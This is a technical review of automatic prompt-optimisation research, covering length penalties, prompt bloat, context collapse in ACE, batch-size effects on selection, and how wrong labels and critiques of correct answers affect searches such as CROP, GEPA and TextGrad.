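A strong enough length penalty can stop a search from adding any useful instructions. In *Promptomatix*, Murthy, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a Salesforce tool that turns a plain task description into an optimised prompt. They tested four penalty weights on 30 prompts for tasks including classification, summarisation and mathematics. The starting prompts averaged 11 tokens and scored about 84.8.

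| Penalty weight (λ) | Final prompt length | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 tokens | 89.08 |
| 0.005 | 16.5 tokens | 88.96 |
| 0.01 | 16.5 tokens | 88.96 |
| 0.05 | 11 tokens | 84.83 |

At λ = 0.05, optimisation left the prompts' length and score unchanged. The penalty did not delete any existing instructions, but the user still lacks the instructions that would have raised the score by 4.25 points.

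The lighter penalties worked well. The first 5.5 extra tokens raised the score by almost 4.2 points, and the next 12.5 raised it by only 0.12. With a simple penalty per token, the 16.5-token prompts would have the best penalised score at any weight between about 0.01 and 0.76 points per token. This range is wide enough that a developer would not need to choose the weight very carefully on these tasks. The score probably averages several metrics, such as exact matches in mathematics and text similarity in summaries, so a four-point gain should not be read as four more correct answers in a hundred.

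The published objective does not explain these choices. Murthy and colleagues define it as

L = L_performance + λ × exp(−λ × prompt length)

The exponential term is described as a penalty on longer prompts, but it shrinks as the prompt grows. It therefore favours short prompts only if the program maximises L, which makes it a bonus for brevity. At λ = 0.05, an 11-token prompt would get a bonus about 0.017 larger than a 29-token prompt. Even if performance is measured from 0 to 1, that difference is worth only 1.7 points, too little to offset the 4.25 points by which the longer prompts scored higher. The software may scale the terms differently, or λ may affect the search in some other way. Either way, a developer could not predict from the formula that λ = 0.05 would block every improvement.

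### Prompt bloat

Searches without a length penalty often have the opposite problem. Their prompts accumulate special cases, because critiques of wrong answers tend to lead to new rules. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this prompt bloat in *ESPO*. They compared GEPA with their own optimiser, also called ESPO, on seven benchmarks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer the questions and starting both searches from deliberately poor prompts. GEPA's final prompts averaged 1,878 characters and 70.9% accuracy, while ESPO's averaged 1,004 characters and 74.7%.

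Liu and colleagues attribute the bloat in GEPA's prompts partly to how few errors it reads at a time. With three errors per round, they estimate that it needs about 15 rounds to cover every common kind of failure, and meanwhile it writes overlapping or contradictory rules for errors with the same cause. It also has only one way of revising a prompt, so when a revision fails to fix an error, it adds more rules. It may also choose a long prompt because that prompt happened to do well on a small validation set.

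ESPO groups all the training errors into three to seven patterns before it writes anything. It then generates candidate prompts in several ways, including merging redundant rules and removing rules that apply where they should not. It uses length only to break ties between candidates. The comparison with GEPA shows that much of GEPA's text was unnecessary on some tasks. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, GEPA's prompt had 2,845 characters and scored 44.0%, while ESPO's had 1,008 and scored 44.8%. Because the two methods differ in so many ways, the comparison does not show that shorter prompts caused ESPO's higher accuracy.

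*Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) found a similar pattern within single runs. On HotpotQA, most of the improvement came early, and the prompt kept growing while its score on development data stayed about the same. On a set of mathematics problems, later and longer prompts did not always beat earlier, shorter ones.

Extra rules can also make a prompt worse on new questions. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, give an example from object counting. An instruction to list every item before counting helps with any question, but an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables helps only if tomatoes come up. They define the inefficiency of a prompt p as

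I(p) = tokens in p × (1 − average scope of its rules)

The scope of a rule is its average relevance, from 0 to 1, across the inputs the prompt should handle. A prompt's inefficiency is its length multiplied by one minus the average scope of its rules. This penalises rare rules even more than a plain length penalty does. For example, a 200-token prompt with four rules that apply to every question has an inefficiency of zero. Adding a 20-token rule with a scope of 0.02 lowers the average scope to 0.804 and raises the inefficiency to 220 × 0.196, or about 43. The increase is more than twice the new rule's length because the lower average applies to the whole prompt.

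TextReg uses a language model to sort each critique instead of calculating this number. The three groups are general rules, patches for particular cases, and remarks about style, and the program keeps only the general rules. With this filter and a second check on each rewritten prompt, accuracy on harder or altered versions of the tasks was up to 11.8% higher than with TextGrad.

However, the filter counts "rare edge conditions" as evidence against a rule. That is sensible for the tomatoes but wrong for the group bookings, and a small batch of examples gives the model little basis for telling the two apart. TextReg also gives advice more credit when similar advice recurs, but advice that matters on 2% of questions will seldom recur.

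A prompt's length can be a symptom of overfitting rather than the problem itself. *SAGE* (2026) describes an optimiser that instructs the rewriting model to keep every existing rule while avoiding bloat. On FiNER, a task of labelling figures in financial documents, the optimiser's prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens of increasingly fine distinctions and did poorly on test data. On AppWorld, which tests agents that operate simulated apps such as email and payments, the same optimiser produced the shortest prompts of the methods compared, at about 1,500 tokens, because its error analysis identified a specific fix.

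### Brevity bias and context collapse

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, criticise GEPA for favouring short prompts too much. They use the term "brevity bias" for a tendency of prompt optimisers to drift towards short, generic instructions. Their clearest example comes from earlier work on generating software tests, where repeated optimisation kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected." This instruction gives no guidance on testing a particular program's unusual inputs or known faults.

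The two complaints are compatible, because tasks differ in how much detail they need. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that HotpotQA often benefits more from concise instructions, which agrees with the results from ESPO. On AppWorld, an agent must know many facts about how each app behaves. GEPA's prompt raised the share of completed tasks there from 63.7% to 64.9%. ACE, Zhang and colleagues' method, raised it to 76.2% with a much longer collection of notes. ACE also differs from GEPA in how it learns from errors, so length may explain only part of the gap.

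A prompt can also leave out general knowledge and still contain narrow rules. The GEPA prompt for AppWorld includes some useful advice about the apps, but also an instruction to file documents from March under Rome and those from April under Santorini. That instruction looks like a detail from one training task, and a token-count penalty would not favour removing it over useful advice of the same length.

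Zhang and colleagues also document a much more sudden loss, which they call context collapse. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a language model keeps notes on what it has learned and rewrites all of them after each task. On AppWorld, the results around step 60 were as follows:

| Stage | Length of notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | none | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
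| Step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

A single rewrite removed more than 99% of the text in an agent's notes and lowered its accuracy by 9.6 points, so the agent did worse than it had with no notes. This happened because the model had to reproduce the very long notes in full and wrote a short summary instead, not because of a length penalty.

This collapse is not strictly over-optimisation, since no proxy score went up as the notes shrank. Dynamic Cheatsheet works without known answers and replaces the old notes at every step, so it has no test that could reject a bad rewrite. An optimiser that compares each new prompt with the old one might catch such a large drop, but it could still miss the loss of a single rare rule in an otherwise good rewrite. The collapse is also only one case study, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often it happens.

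To avoid losing instructions, ACE stores its notes as separate entries instead of rewriting the whole text. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or done harm. After a task, one model identifies the lessons from the attempt, and a second model writes only the new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the collection. No language model has to copy out the old entries, so none of them can be lost in this step. To limit growth, the program compares the meanings of entries and merges near-duplicates.

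Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with and without incremental edits. The agent completed 76.2% of the AppWorld tasks with them and 67.3% without. The edits therefore account for 8.9 points of ACE's total gain of 12.5. On a stricter measure, which requires the agent to complete every variant of a task, its score fell from 64.3% to 46.4% without the edits.

Because ACE keeps so much text, it used more than twice as many input tokens per task as GEPA on AppWorld. In a separate test with GPT-5.1, the provider served 91.8% of ACE's input from its cache, which cut the bill for input tokens by 82.6%. Shorter prompts can get the same discount, so ACE still costs more, but the difference in money is much smaller than one would expect from the token counts. A penalty weight that doesn't account for the discount overstates the cost of each rule.

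### When a length cap helps

A developer can also set a hard limit on prompt length. Below the limit, extra rules aren't penalised, so the refund rule stays in the prompt. Once the prompt is full, the rewriting model has to shorten or remove existing text before it can add anything new.

Wang (2026), in *Optimizing GEPA for production*, reports how caps on prompt length worked at Decagon, a company that sells AI agents for customer service. Decagon used GEPA to optimise the prompt of a model that checks conversations for made-up or inconsistent statements. GEPA has no built-in cap, so the company wrote the limit into the instructions for the model that rewrites the prompt. The report is a company's account of a single classification task.

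| Setting | Prompt length | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | over 5,000 characters | reference |
| Cap of 1,500 characters | about 1,000 characters | −0.8% |
| Cap of 500 characters | about 400 characters | −3% |

Decagon measured every setting on held-out data, and the prompt without a length cap did best. Wang describes caps as essential regularisation that prevents overfitting, but if that were their main effect, they should have improved performance on new examples. The figures suggest that on this task the company could remove about four fifths of the prompt with little loss of performance, and that the tighter cap began to remove text that mattered.

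Wang's better evidence of overfitting comes from an experiment in which Decagon raised the number of examples from 50 to 500. The prompt became 75% longer and performance fell by 2%. Wang attributes this to the search encountering more unusual cases and adding a rule for each. But the larger run also used ten times as much computation, so the extra rounds of rewriting may have contributed. The prompt was also 16% shorter with 100 examples than with 50, so its length did not rise steadily with the number of examples. The whole dataset had just over 600 examples. If the held-out set excluded the 500 used for the search, it had roughly 100, and a 2% drop would be about two conversations.

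ACE's results on FiNER show how much the right cap depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues limited ACE's notes to 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 tokens and measured accuracies of 78.6%, 78.4% and 78.3%, compared with 70.7% without notes. Even the 10,000-token limit is about eight times the length of Decagon's uncapped prompt. Decagon's task has two labels, while FiNER has 139. At roughly four characters per token, a cap of 1,500 characters would leave fewer than three tokens to explain each FiNER label, so a cap that removes repetition from Decagon's prompt would remove most of the definitions needed for FiNER.

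Whether a rare rule survives also depends on how the prompt is shortened. Merging two entries with the same meaning is fairly safe, since the content stays in the prompt. But when ACE reaches its limit, it also prunes old entries and those with low utility. If utility depends on how often an entry has helped, the refund rule would be among the first removed, because it can't help with 98% of questions.

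## Why small batches make length penalties worse

A batch of three questions contains no group booking 94% of the time, so it usually shows no benefit from the refund rule. But the rule's length is known exactly without running any questions. A penalty on answer length creates a similar imbalance, because measuring how often a prompt's answers are right takes many more answers than the one needed to see that it produces long answers.

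The accuracy of a single answer is either 0 or 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash solves 51.2% of GSM8K with the answer-only prompt, so one result is about as uninformative as a coin toss. The length of the same answer can be measured exactly. Lengths also vary between questions, but answers average 9 tokens with the answer-only prompt and 50 with CROP's concise prompt, so one answer from each will usually show which prompt produces shorter answers.

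The batch affects the search in two places. Its critiques shape the next prompt, and its scores determine which prompt the search keeps.

### What a small batch does to the critiques

CROP requests an accuracy critique for every answer, including correct ones. The accuracy critic's only stated goal is to improve the metric, and a correct answer already has full marks. But the brevity critic can nearly always find a few words to cut. When an answer is correct but wordy, the rewriting model therefore receives useful criticism only about length.

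*Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (Ding, Hong and colleagues, 2026) includes some critiques from a TextGrad search run without a length penalty on algebra problems. In one batch of five, every answer was correct, and the critic wrote that no feedback was needed. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) describes a search with this behaviour built in. A correct answer returns only a success message, while a wrong one returns the expected answer and a request to revise the prompt.

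Batches with no wrong answers are common when the starting prompt is good. With "Think step by step", Gemini solves 95.3% of GSM8K, so if questions are independent, it answers all B questions in a batch correctly with probability 0.953^B.

| Batch size | Chance of no wrong answers | Expected number of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 87% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 128 | 0.2% | 6.0 |

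At B = 1, about 19 in 20 updates would be based only on a critique of length. A larger batch doesn't change the ratio of critiques, since at B = 128 there are still about six wrong answers and up to 128 critiques of length. But with the larger batch, the rewriting model receives critiques of some wrong answers before it changes the prompt.

This process should partly correct itself. Once a prompt tells the model not to show its working, nearly half of the GSM8K answers are wrong, and the answers may be too short to trigger a critique for length. The next critique is then fairly likely to ask for working. On its own, the proposal step might make the search swing between long and short answers.

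The correction can fail, though. Ding and colleagues print one critique, from a batch of ten, in which the prompt had come to forbid the task model from showing its work and the model had answered −1 instead of 1. The critic recommended an instruction to double-check every calculation "internally", and did not suggest lifting the ban. That instruction is of little use to GPT-4o-mini, which has no separate reasoning stage. Ding and colleagues present this critique as an example of specific, actionable feedback.

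### What a small batch does to selection

CROP scores each prompt once, on the batch drawn for that step, and remembers the prompt with the best score so far. The calculations below use the published GSM8K averages for Gemini with λ = 0.2. They assume that the questions are independent and that every answer has its prompt's average length. At B = 1, each prompt can then get only two scores:

| Prompt | Score if correct | Score if wrong |
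|---|---|---|
| CROP's prompt | 0.950 | −0.050 |
| Answer only | 0.991 | −0.009 |

The answer-only prompt loses only if its own answer is wrong and the answer from CROP's prompt is right. The probability of that is 0.488 × 0.934, or about 46%, so the answer-only prompt wins 54% of single comparisons even though its exact score is 0.381 lower.

The answer-only prompt wins so often because of ties. Both answers are right 48% of the time and both are wrong 3% of the time. Without a length penalty, these comparisons would be ties, and the answer-only prompt would win only 3% of all comparisons. With a penalty, it wins every tie too.

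At B = 1, any penalty λ above zero and below about 4.9 gives the same 54%, because even a tiny deduction breaks a tie. Lowering λ from 0.2 to 0.01, the lowest value Shah and colleagues tried, would therefore not protect the reasoning.

A search that keeps its best score so far favours the short prompt even more. One correct answer gives the answer-only prompt a score of 0.991, and CROP's prompt can't regain the lead because its maximum score is 0.950. If the search tries three answer-only prompts, there is an 88% chance that at least one answers its question correctly.

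Testing both prompts on the same question would not help with a batch of one (B = 1). If CROP's prompt solves every question that the answer-only prompt solves, the answer-only prompt wins 58% of the time. With three shared questions, the default batch in DSPy's version of GEPA, the answer-only prompt would still win 19% of the time if the score included this penalty. GEPA would then have to catch the mistake in its later test on a full validation set.

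### When a larger batch helps

As the batch grows, the problem disappears quickly on GSM8K but not on LogiQA. The table gives the probability that the answer-only prompt beats CROP's prompt in one comparison, under the same assumptions and with a separate batch for each prompt.

| Batch size | GSM8K | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 75% |
| 3 | 21% | 63% |
| 5 | 10% | 58% |
| 10 | 2% | 52% |
| 128 | effectively 0 | 68% |
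| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 90% |

At B = 128, the standard error of the difference between the two GSM8K scores is about 0.049. The expected gap of 0.381 is more than seven times that, so chance would almost never reverse the order. A reversal would be rare even with ten examples.

LogiQA is different because the exact score slightly favours the answer-only prompt at this penalty weight. Very small batches also favour that prompt because they produce more ties. Ties become less common as the batch grows, and by B = 10 the two prompts are almost equally likely to win. In larger batches, the estimates become precise enough to pick up the answer-only prompt's small advantage, so raising the batch size from 128 to 1,000 would make the search more likely to remove the reasoning. If CROP's prompt actually has a small advantage that errors in the published averages hide, detecting it would take a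 very large batch.

Lowering the penalty weight does not remove the need for large batches either. At λ = 0.05, which is below the break-even weight for LogiQA, CROP's prompt has the higher exact score by about 0.022. That gap would reach two standard errors only with roughly 4,000 examples per prompt. On a task where reasoning adds only a few points, the developer needs both a suitable λ and far more data than a typical update uses.

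### CROP's evidence for prompt collapse

Shah and colleagues report that small batches cause this failure in practice. They call it prompt collapse, meaning that the search settles on an instruction that removes the intermediate reasoning. They say a rewriting model that works from one example at a time often overfits to the length penalty and strips out instructions the task model needs, while a batch of 128 keeps the search stable. As evidence, they print prompts from three versions of the search on object counting.

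| Rewriting model | Batch size | Instructions in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | Be concise, go "straight to the answer", and leave out restatements and "redundant explanatory sentences" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 128 | Use "extreme conciseness", with no filler, restatements or full sentences, and "Simply provide the final sum" |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 128 | Give only the answer, with no explanations |

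The wording of the second prompt does not support Shah and colleagues' description of it as the only one that balances brevity with reasoning. It asks for only the final sum, whereas the prompt from the single-example search rules out redundant explanations, which leaves room for useful ones. The supposedly optimal prompt therefore seems at least as likely to suppress working.

Shah and colleagues give no token counts for these three prompts and no accuracy figures, which could settle the question. They also print only one prompt per setting. Language models produce different text from run to run, so a second search might have kept the reasoning at B = 1 or lost it at B = 128. They describe "extreme variance" in the critiques at B = 1 but publish no measurement of it.

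The paper's appendix lists a different CROP prompt for the same task, which asks for a single line of addition. The published accuracy probably belongs to that prompt, since the answers averaged about 20 tokens, enough for a short sum and a final line. The accuracy of the "optimal" prompt in the ablation is therefore unknown.

The two searches may also have differed in how many examples they saw. If both made the same number of updates, the one at B = 128 saw 128 times as many examples as the one at B = 1. Shah and colleagues report neither the number of updates nor any batch size between 1 and 128, so their results cannot show how large a batch has to be.

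The selection calculation makes their claim plausible. On object counting, the answer-only prompt would beat CROP's appendix prompt in 68% of comparisons at B = 1, but at B = 128 the appendix prompt would lead by 0.264, almost six standard errors.

The failure with Gemini 2.0 Flash needs a different explanation, because it happened at B = 128. If the prompt the model wrote was about as inaccurate as the answer-only baseline, that prompt would almost never have beaten a good concise prompt on a batch of that size. More likely, the search never produced a good concise prompt. Shah and colleagues say that this model kept fitting the prompt to quirks of individual examples, and that extensive changes to its instructions didn't fix the problem.

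Other work supports the idea that the rewriting model matters. *C-MOP* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) optimised prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, using as the rewriter first the same model and then a version of it trained to reason at length. With the reasoning version, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 58.2 to 64.5 on Liar, a set of political statements to classify as true or false. Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, rose from 83.5% to 86.2%. Wang likewise reports that small models failed as the rewriter in Decagon's tests of GEPA. None of these tests included a penalty on answer length.

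### Batch size when only accuracy counts

Several studies have varied the batch size in searches that scored only accuracy, and they disagree about the best value. Yan and colleagues found a gain of more than 8% on Liar as the batch grew from 4 to 128, and no further gain from larger batches. This result agrees with the preference for 128 in CROP, but it comes from one classification task.

In *DLPO*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared five smaller batch sizes. They optimised prompts on 50 training questions from GSM8K, ran each search with three random seeds, and tested the results on several datasets. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation on two of these datasets.

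| Batch size | GSM8K | Object counting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.3% ± 1.0 | 79.7% ± 12.7 |
| 6 | 93.2% ± 2.3 | 85.0% ± 13.9 |
| 9 | 93.3% ± 1.6 | 77.0% ± 8.7 |
| 12 | 93.7% ± 1.5 | 79.7% ± 13.6 |
| 15 | 89.7% ± 7.5 | 80.0% ± 12.3 |

The results show no clear trend between batch sizes of 3 and 12. On object counting, they vary so much between runs that three runs could not reveal a difference of several points. This variation is also a reason to distrust the single prompts in the CROP ablation. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop on GSM8K at a batch size of 15 to too few prompt updates. They kept the total number of scored answers the same for every batch size, so larger batches meant fewer updates.

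*Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* uses the opposite design, fixing the number of updates at 15 for batches of 1, 3 and 5, so the larger batches go through the training examples more often. Both designs are reasonable, but fixing the amount of data can make large batches look bad because they allow fewer revisions, and fixing the number of updates can make them look good because they use more data.

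Ding and colleagues tested the widest range of batch sizes on a reasoning task. GPT-4o-mini answered algebra problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and GPT-4o wrote the critiques and new prompts. Each search went through the training examples twice, and each setting had five runs. With 350 training problems, a batch of ten gave the best test accuracy. Batches of five were less stable. In the plotted runs, their validation accuracy was more than 20 points higher at iteration 56 than at iteration 24. Much larger batches gave smoother progress but worse prompts.

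Some of that decline could again be due to fewer updates, since two passes through 350 problems allow 140 updates with batches of five but only about seven with batches of 100. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by using the whole training set in every update, so each search made the same number of updates regardless of set size. Test accuracy peaked at around 50 problems and then fell with larger sets.

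With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critic and the smaller Flash-Lite as the task model, accuracy in the same kind of test began to fall at about ten problems, even though the models accept more than a million tokens. The best batch size with the full training set was also smaller, at five. Ding and colleagues conclude that the right size depends on the models and that a developer generally can't predict it.

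### Long critiques and conflicting advice

Large batches can hurt because they can give the rewriting model conflicting critiques, such as one in favour of more detailed working and another in favour of less. The model reads both and may follow either one or attempt both. Numerical training avoids this by averaging gradients, so that opposing ones partly or fully cancel.

The critiques that Ding and colleagues print from batches of 100 show this over a single run. The critique at iteration 2 listed an unfinished sentence in the prompt and a need for clearer instructions about the final answer. At iteration 4, the sentence was still unfinished, and the critique also included a request to show every calculation step. By iteration 6, the criticism was that the prompt encouraged long explanations. The only critique printed from a batch of ten was more focused, with detailed advice on avoiding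 one calculation error.

The complaint at iteration 6 is odd because the search had no length penalty. The critic wrote that shorter output would make the correctness check faster. The wording of its instructions may have caused this. Shah and colleagues print the instructions for their accuracy critic, which describe the metric as "The runtime of string-based function that checks if the prediction is correct". A model could easily interpret that as a request to reduce the running time. Ding and colleagues also built on TextGrad, so their critic may have received similar wording. If so, an accuracy critic can add to the pressure for short answers that it is supposed to counteract.

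The number of tokens probably matters more than the number of examples. In the algebra experiment, each example included a question, its reference solution and the model's working, and came to about 900 tokens, so 100 examples took up about 90,000. On object counting, 128 step-by-step answers from Gemini take up only about 13,000 tokens before the questions and critiques are added. CROP may therefore be able to handle a batch of 128 on short tasks but not on difficult mathematics.

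Yan and colleagues also suspected that large batches produce contradictory critiques. Their method, C-MOP, scores the prompt on 128 examples but gives the critic only about 30 of them. It groups the examples by meaning and selects more from groups with higher error rates. From each group, it picks typical failures, typical successes, and pairs of similar questions where the model got one right and the other wrong.

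Replacing this selection method with random sampling lowered the F1 score on Liar from 64.5 to 59.8, and accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard from 86.2% to 83.2%. In a search with a length penalty, the selection method could ensure that the critic is given wrong answers even when they are rare. At CROP's error rate on GSM8K, a random sample of 30 would contain one or two wrong answers.

### Carrying information between batches

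Another way to deal with small batches is to reuse information from earlier ones. Researchers call this momentum, after a neural network training technique that adds part of the previous updates to the current one.

Peng and colleagues tested momentum, which shows the rewriting model the last three critiques along with the current one. Momentum reached a target accuracy in fewer steps, but the final prompts were worse and less stable than those from a method that shows the model good and bad past prompts. They left momentum out of their recommended combination. Yan and colleagues also tested momentum without their grouping of similar critiques. Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 84.0% to 82.5%, while the score on Liar rose from 60.4 to 61.1.

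With a length penalty, this version of momentum might make matters worse. At B = 1 on GSM8K, four consecutive step-by-step answers are all correct 82% of the time, so the rewriting model would usually receive four complaints about length and none about accuracy. Peng and colleagues also tell the model that if the feedback keeps pointing to similar issues, earlier changes were too small and it should propose more significant ones. The model could then respond to four requests to cut a few words by cutting the reasoning altogether.

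C-MOP instead keeps a pool of past critiques, groups those with similar meanings and reduces the weight of each by 10% per round. An old critique about a wrong answer could stay in the pool for several rounds, but a frequent critique about length would build up more weight. Because the method prioritises recurring advice, it would need a way to balance the two kinds of critique.

Sampling-based momentum, the method that Ding and colleagues propose, reuses past prompts and their scores:

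1. The program keeps every earlier prompt with a running average of its validation accuracy.
2. It adds random noise to the averages and shortlists the five prompts with the highest totals, so a good prompt with an unlucky score still has a chance.
3. It tests the five on a new small batch and updates their averages.
4. It rewrites the prompt that did best on that batch.

With training batches of five, this raised TextGrad's average test accuracy over six tasks from 73.0% to 74.1%. A variant that switches among the shortlisted prompts while writing the new one reached 74.6%. The gains are modest, but the method accumulates evidence about accuracy without lengthening the critiques. If the running average included CROP's penalty, a second batch of five would reduce the chance of ranking the answer-only prompt first from 10% to 2% on GSM8K, but would not help on LogiQA.

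Studies of accuracy-only searches cannot show which batch size is safe under a length penalty. In those searches, a batch without errors is mostly a wasted step, because the critic has nothing to correct and the scores tie. With a length penalty, the same batch produces a request for shorter answers and breaks the tie in favour of the shorter prompt. To measure the effect, an experiment would have to vary the batch size under a fixed penalty weight, run each setting several times, and report the held-out accuracy and answer length of every prompt returned. It would also have to control separately for the number of updates and the number of examples.

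## Wrong feedback and the selection of lucky prompts

A larger batch reduces chance errors in the scores, but it does not correct a wrong answer key or a critic's bad advice. These faults enter the search at different points and have different effects.

Unlike a chance error, a wrong label in the answer key gives the same misleading result every time the search uses it. Even when the score is correct, the critique can be unhelpful. For example, the critic might attribute a calculation error to the length of the answer, though the acceptance test may still reject the resulting prompt.

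A few wrong labels rarely change which prompt ranks higher. Take a multiple-choice test with four options in which a share ε of the labels is wrong, and suppose that both the wrong labels and the model's wrong answers fall evenly on the other three options. A prompt with true accuracy a then has an expected score of

(1 − ε) × a + ε × (1 − a) / 3.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true difference of 10 points between two prompts shrinks to 8.7 points, but the better prompt still scores higher. The worse prompt scores higher only when more than three quarters of the labels are wrong, and it leads by 3.3 points if all of them are. Errors are more dangerous when they follow a pattern that an instruction can reproduce, such as a compliance label corrupted in the same way each time.

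### Training on wrong answers

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the extreme case by replacing the training answers with wrong ones. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for every model role, including answering the questions and rewriting the prompts. The three datasets were GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions), Web of Lies (puzzles about who is telling the truth) and Multistep Arithmetic (calculations with made-up operators).

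Each search went once through 30 training questions in batches of three, which gave ten updates. The critiques were based on correct labels, wrong labels or no labels. For the wrong labels, Melcer and colleagues used the next option in GPQA, a random answer in Web of Lies, and the true result plus a random whole number between −10 and 10 in Multistep Arithmetic. Each question always had the same wrong label.

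They also compared two ways of accepting a new prompt. In the unvalidated searches, the new prompt always replaced the old one. In the validated searches, the program wrote three candidates, tested them on 50 other questions, and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt. Each unvalidated configuration had 30 trials, but each validated one had only 5 because the validated searches used so many tokens.

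Wrong training labels did not significantly reduce accuracy on any dataset, with or without validation. Missing labels lowered accuracy on Web of Lies in the unvalidated searches, but not on the other two datasets.

Melcer and colleagues think the searches mostly learned general advice, such as using a particular answer format, reasoning step by step, or staying under the length limit. A critic can give such advice without knowing the right answer. They also found that asking the model to improve the prompt, without showing it any examples, significantly raised accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic, which supports this explanation. A wrong label also shows what kind of answer the task calls for. In Web of Lies, a random label will often say "yes" or "no" where the model wrote "unknown", which may be why wrong labels did less damage there than missing ones.

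These results count against treating critiques as gradients. In numerical training, a wrong label pushes the weights towards the wrong answer, and repeated passes over a small dataset usually lead the network to memorise it. Melcer and colleagues ran some searches for 100 updates, or ten passes through the 30 training questions, with five trials per dataset. They found no sign of overfitting, since accuracy on those questions was about the same after the tenth pass as after the first. Searches run with wrong labels did not learn those labels either.

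Other optimisers, however, can fit the examples they read. In a diagnostic test, Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, gave a GPT-5 optimiser the test questions and answers as feedback. Accuracy on those questions was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the optimiser did not have them.

The evidence that wrong labels are harmless is also much weaker for validated searches, the kind most developers would run. Melcer and colleagues calculate that if wrong labels caused a large loss, of 0.8 standard deviations, a single comparison would have a 79% chance of detecting it in unvalidated searches but only a 12% chance in validated ones.

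In one exploratory test, searches that used TextGrad's sequence of critiques did lose accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic when both the training and validation labels were wrong (p = 0.0238, against a threshold of 0.025). This was one of six such comparisons, and six independent comparisons with no real effect would produce at least one result below the threshold about 14% of the time. There is a plausible mechanism for the loss, however, because a correct answer almost never matches a label that is off by a random number, so nearly every prompt scores close to zero and the acceptance test cannot detect an improvement.

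### A false rule that raised accuracy

In Web of Lies, the task model must work out whether each of three people tells the truth. Sometimes the statements don't settle this, and the right answer is "unknown". One of the most accurate prompts that Melcer and colleagues found falsely claimed that the puzzles always have definite answers, and told the model to dig deeper whenever it was tempted to answer "unknown".

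The rule against answering "unknown" came from a batch of three puzzles in which the task model had given that answer every time. In this run, a language model acted as critic and graded the answers from 0 to 100 without seeing the answer key. The program used the key only to improve the critic's own prompt. The critic scored one answer 0 and wrote that all three people in the puzzle told the truth, although the statements left one person's status open. The next critique extended the mistake to the whole dataset, describing the puzzles as designed to have definite answers. The rewriting model added this to the prompt, and within two iterations the wording changed from "avoid concluding 'unknown' prematurely" to a near-total ban.

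The ban helped because the model often answered "unknown" when it was stuck, and that answer was rarely right. Let q be the share of puzzles on which the model answers "unknown", r the share of those answers that are right, and s the share of the same puzzles that it solves once the prompt forbids "unknown". The ban changes accuracy by

q × (s − r).

Suppose the model answers "unknown" on 40% of puzzles, and a tenth of those answers are right. If it solves 30% of the same puzzles under the ban, overall accuracy rises by 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.1), or 8 points. On a different set with the same share of "unknown" answers, half of those answers might be right. If the model then solved only 20% of those puzzles under the ban, accuracy would fall by 12 points.

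Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking, because the prompt exploits how often each answer occurs in the test. It gives up accuracy on puzzles whose answer is "unknown" to gain accuracy on puzzles with more common answers. Some of the gain may still reflect better reasoning, since the rule also pushes the model to keep working. When Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections separately, they identified the section containing the rule as important, but that section also recommended several methods of deduction.

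The rule improves the prompt for a user who only wants high accuracy on puzzles like these, but despite the better score, it makes the prompt worse for a user who needs the model to recognise insufficient evidence. The search already included validation, and more validation puzzles from the same source would only have confirmed the rule's advantage. A set with more "unknown" answers would expose the problem.

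Critiques based on the true answers usually led to milder instructions, such as to try several approaches before answering "unknown". These described the task more accurately, but the model often still gave up early and scored lower.

### Critiques of correct answers

CROP and TextGrad request critiques of both correct and wrong answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *STEVE* that critiquing correct answers can damage a prompt. In their main example, GPT-3.5 Turbo started with a prompt that scored 74.1%. One update based on a wrong answer raised accuracy to 88.9%, but one based on a correct answer lowered it to 38.5%. Xu and colleagues regard critiques of correct answers as noise. Their instructions ask the critic to be "very creative, critical, and intelligent", so it is likely to suggest changes even when nothing is wrong.

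The effect was much smaller in longer searches. The table compares versions of STEVE, the paper's method, after 12 steps with GPT-4o as both the critic and the rewriting model.

| Source of critiques | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | 76.3% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct answers only | 76.5% | 86.8% | 76.1% |
| All answers | 82.5% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| Wrong answers only | 84.1% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
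| Wrong answers only, with a check for regressions | 86.2% | 93.2% | 95.7% |

Critiques of correct answers alone changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction. The test sets had 100 questions each, so these changes could easily be due to chance. The better results from critiques of wrong answers are more convincing because they appear on all three tasks.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that wrong labels do little harm. With wrong labels, the critic treats correct answers as failures, so many of the critiques in those searches must also have recommended unnecessary changes. One possible reason for the difference is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the task model, performs better with a muddled prompt than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already very old when Xu and colleagues published.

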